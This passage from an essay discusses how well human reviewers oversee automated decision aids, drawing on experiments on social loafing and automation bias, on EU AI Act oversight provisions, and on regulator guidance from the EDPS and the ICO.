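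Very long blocks of reviewing would bring back the vigilance decrement, which Mackworth's volunteers showed within half an hour. Two people who each have half a shift's worth of calls could instead swap every half-hour, with one reviewing while the other answers the phone. This takes no more staff time than having both of them do both jobs at once. Swapping suits posts or X-ray images, which the incoming reviewer can judge one at a time, but it suits a radar screen less well because each swap would require a handover of the current picture.

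A reviewer could also start each block with a few cases for unaided practice, with the software's verdicts hidden. Ten minutes of manual work improved monitoring in the Task Battery experiments. The schedule has to allow time for this practice, since sixty extra cases at 40 seconds each take 40 minutes.

Rotation can also mean moving people out of the reviewing job altogether. The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux for term limits or rotation in oversight roles, so that reviewers do not come to share the interests of the organisation they check. This is a reasonable safeguard, but frequent replacement would also remove the reviewers with the most experience of the aid's mistakes.

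### Crews of two

A second reviewer might make up for a busy one who checks too little. Skitka and her colleagues tested this in their simulated cockpit, in an experiment published in 2000. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in crews of two. In each crew, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, but both members were responsible for monitoring the gauges and the map. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

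On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong directives. Crews did not differ significantly from individuals on either measure. If both crew members had monitored independently and as well as a person working alone, a crew would have missed only about 0.6 of the six unannounced events. With 48 crews and 48 individuals, the experiment would very probably have detected an improvement that large.

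This experiment is unusually relevant because the co-pilots were reviewers with added duties. It shows that a second person who is busy with something else may add very little. It cannot show whether the arithmetic caused this, because no co-pilot was free to monitor all the time. Skitka also did not record what each crew member looked at, so some co-pilots may have noticed a problem and not spoken up.

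Cymek, Jahn and Manzey of the Technical University of Berlin later recorded participants' checking directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. They had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant. The participants calculated orders for chemicals, replaced coolant and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of each reaction chamber. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to open two readings. Half the participants believed that a partner at the next workstation shared the monitoring and that only the team's result would count.

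People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while those with a partner each checked 85. The two partners together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. Two people who each checked 112 independently would have covered about 137.

The pairs fell short because each person did less, which psychologists call *social loafing*, not because partners duplicated each other's work. If two people each check 85 diagnoses at random, they should cover about 119 between them, and the pairs covered slightly more. The experiment measured effort but not missed errors, because the automation never failed.

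In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants again had several tasks, but the automation now sometimes failed. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even a pair's combined results were no better than one person's. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, however, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* also reports that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing.

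This is more encouraging than the cockpit study, where making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Individual feedback may matter more when people share a task, because a team score doesn't show who did the checking. An organisation that pays for two reviewers should therefore score each of them separately.

### Checking after a robot

The first checker can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked students to find scratches, cracked components and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except in a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board they examined.

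Some students worked alone. Others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The inspection was staged. The marks covered every defect in the first 240 pictures but missed 5 of the 24 in the last 80. The analysis covered 42 students.

Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, compared with 3.3 for students working after the robot. Yet the two groups examined similar areas, roughly 90% of each board, took similar amounts of time, and gave similar ratings of their own effort and sense of responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people kept searching in the same way but paid less attention to what they saw, as some of Manzey's students seem to have done.

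The result needs some caution because the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would put it just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The experiment also cannot separate social loafing from ordinary complacency, because no students worked with the same marks from a robot described as a tool. Either way, a manager could not have detected the problem by timing the students or tracking their mouse movements.

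The robot still improved the overall result. People working alone found about 80% of the 96 defects and missed around 19. The robot missed 5, and the students who checked after it missed fewer than 2 of those. Had they been as attentive as people working alone, they would have missed fewer than 1.

### When two reviewers are independent

The EDPS describes two forms of the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person confirms an important decision. In the sequential form, one reviewer decides and another confirms or challenges the decision. In the parallel form, both decide at the same time without knowing each other's answer. The experiments suggest that hiding the answer matters more than deciding at the same time.

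Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested people who inspected one after the other. They searched noisy images for a rare letter E, a task meant to resemble reading mammograms. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither put in less effort than people working alone. Together they found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person and about 64% expected from two people performing independently at the solo rate. They also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 per pair compared with 1.6 for one person.

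In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from a colleague. The marks were correct for the first 240 images and then stopped. These inspectors spent less time on each image than the first inspectors (7.0 seconds versus 8.9), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many targets they found in the last 80 images.

Cymek and Manzey had earlier used the same two arrangements with people who also had two other tasks. Comparing the studies gives some idea of what other duties might add:

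| Second inspector's work | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and two other tasks | No loafing found | Much less checking and fewer defects found |
| Checking only | No loafing found | Less time per image, but no significant loss of targets |

The pattern suggests that a busy second reviewer relies more on a colleague's visible answer, but this is tentative because the two rows come from different tasks. The busy inspectors judged chemical products, while the others searched images in which marks showed exactly where to look. The sudden disappearance of all the marks may also have warned the image inspectors that something had changed, whereas a real colleague would miss one target among many. The busy inspectors who checked less did not put more effort into the other task, for which they alone were responsible.

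Hiding a colleague's answer is not always enough. The chemical-plant partners could not see each other's checks and still did less when only the team's score counted. Two reviewers also lose independence if both see the aid's verdict. In the X-ray example, a reviewer who saw an "all clear" caught 46% of the threats the aid had missed. Two such reviewers, if otherwise independent, would catch 71%. One reviewer who had not seen the verdict would catch 84%. She would also stop 16% of the harmless bags the aid had cleared, compared with less than 4% for the pair.

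A second reviewer could also share the items with the first instead of reviewing them all again. Two full-time reviewers who divide 585 items have 98 seconds for each, but only 49 if both review everything. Two short reviews are probably better when errors are obvious to anyone who looks and people differ in when they look, but one longer review may catch more when errors take time to find.

### Authority to disagree

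A reviewer's independent conclusion has no effect unless she can act on it. The EDPS cites Poland's public employment services, which from 2014 to 2019 used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

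Even where a reviewer may overrule the aid freely, disagreement can cost her more than agreement. Suppose that she thinks the aid is wrong with probability *q*. She receives blame *K* if she overrules it and it was right, and blame *B* if she accepts its answer and it was wrong. Considering only her own interests, she should overrule when qB is greater than (1 − q)K, or

q > K/(K + B)

If managers blame a reviewer equally for wrongly overruling the aid and for wrongly accepting its answer, she can minimise blame by overruling whenever she thinks the aid is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overruling brings four times the blame, she has to be 80% sure that the aid is wrong. If the blame is equal but only one in ten accepted errors is discovered, she has to be 91% sure. A reviewer can therefore form her own judgement on every case and still almost never report that she disagrees with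 the aid. Her recorded first answers would reveal this if they carried no consequences for her.

Letting reviewers put a decision on hold until a colleague has looked at it reduces this problem, because they can do so without being sure that the aid is wrong. This works only if the hold comes before the decision takes effect and a colleague has time to respond.

Record-keeping can discourage reviewers from overriding the aid. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit guidance, tells organisations to log every override and the reasons for it. The log is useful evidence, but if only overrides need an explanation, accepting the aid's answer is quicker. In the greenhouse-gas experiment, even having to type one figure discouraged corrections. Asking for brief reasons on a random sample of acceptances would reduce the imbalance, though it would take extra time.

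Giving reviewers authority also does not determine how they will use it. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fairer recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. They may have been judging for themselves, but by a standard that would not protect the applicants.

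### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Providers, the companies that supply the systems, must enable the people overseeing these systems to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to over-rely on their output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

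Awareness is a modest demand, and in Skitka's training experiment it reduced only commission errors. Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the duty falls mainly on the wrong party. The provider has to enable awareness, but automation bias arises at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it does not decide whether the reviewer has other duties, such as answering the phone. They add that the duty will be difficult to enforce, because somebody would have to establish what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. This is hard to establish when there is no baseline of unaided decisions.

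Under Article 26, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but this is not explicit in Article 26.

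The closest Article 14 comes to a staffing rule is its requirement for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The European Commission's *Article 14* forbids the deployer to act on an identification until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, with an exemption for some uses in areas such as law enforcement and border control. "Separately" suggests that the second person should not merely approve the first one's answer. But both are confirming a match the system proposed, so they can still make the same mistake.

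The Act also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it. These duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law, had moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

The EDPS paper is more specific about working conditions, though it offers no legal interpretation. It rejects common assumptions, including that reviewers have real authority, know what to do and can take over when needed. It recommends giving reviewers enough time for each review and responsibilities that do not overload them.

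The ICO asks organisations to give reviewers a "manageable caseload" and enough resources to spend appropriate time on their tasks. It also asks that reviewers be independent and able to influence senior decisions. An auditor could use the caseload requirement to question a reviewer's second job, since 585 items may be manageable in eight hours but not in four. But an organisation could comply on paper by counting only the items and ignoring the hours available to review them.

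None of these provisions limits a reviewer's other duties or prohibits those that interfere with reviewing, whereas the lookout rule at sea prohibits duties that interfere with keeping a lookout. An employer can therefore assign a trained and authorised person to oversight and also give her a second job. A regulator would then have to argue afterwards that she had inadequate support or time.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise weak checks

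Some critics argue that such rules can do harm even when organisations follow them. Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. A government can then use the reviewer's presence to justify a faulty algorithm that the public might otherwise have rejected, and both the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer when the algorithm fails. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The agency could proceed only with approval from a public review.

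In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price warn against assuming that a person and a machine will combine their strengths. In a passage that the EDPS quotes, they say a hybrid system can foster "the worst of both worlds", with human slowness holding up the machine and its speed impairing human judgement. They want lawmakers to specify the reviewer's role, which could be to catch errors, to explain a decision to the person it affects, or to treat that person with dignity. A reviewer could do either of the last two without catching a high proportion of errors.

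The EDPS accepts much of this criticism. In its paper, it says that oversight cannot make up for a defective system, that organisations should not use reviewers as scapegoats, and that evidence should guide the design of oversight. It advises deployers to treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. It also recommends regular external audits of how far reviewers depend on the system. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in addition to other obligations, so a reviewer's presence alone does not make a system lawful.

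This answers the claim that regulators regard any human presence as sufficient. It does not fully answer Green, who wants evidence that the oversight works before an agency adopts the algorithm, while the EDPS can only recommend testing. Green's own evidence shows that people often oversee algorithms badly, but not that agencies would choose better algorithms if the law stopped requiring a reviewer. Some agencies might instead automate the decision completely.

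The disagreement would be much narrower if regulators required organisations to measure how many of the aid's errors their reviewers catch under their normal workload. The ICO comes close by suggesting "mystery shopping", a form of seeded error in which the organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information. But it lists this as an option to consider, so an organisation can meet the ICO's stated expectations without learning its reviewers' catch rate.
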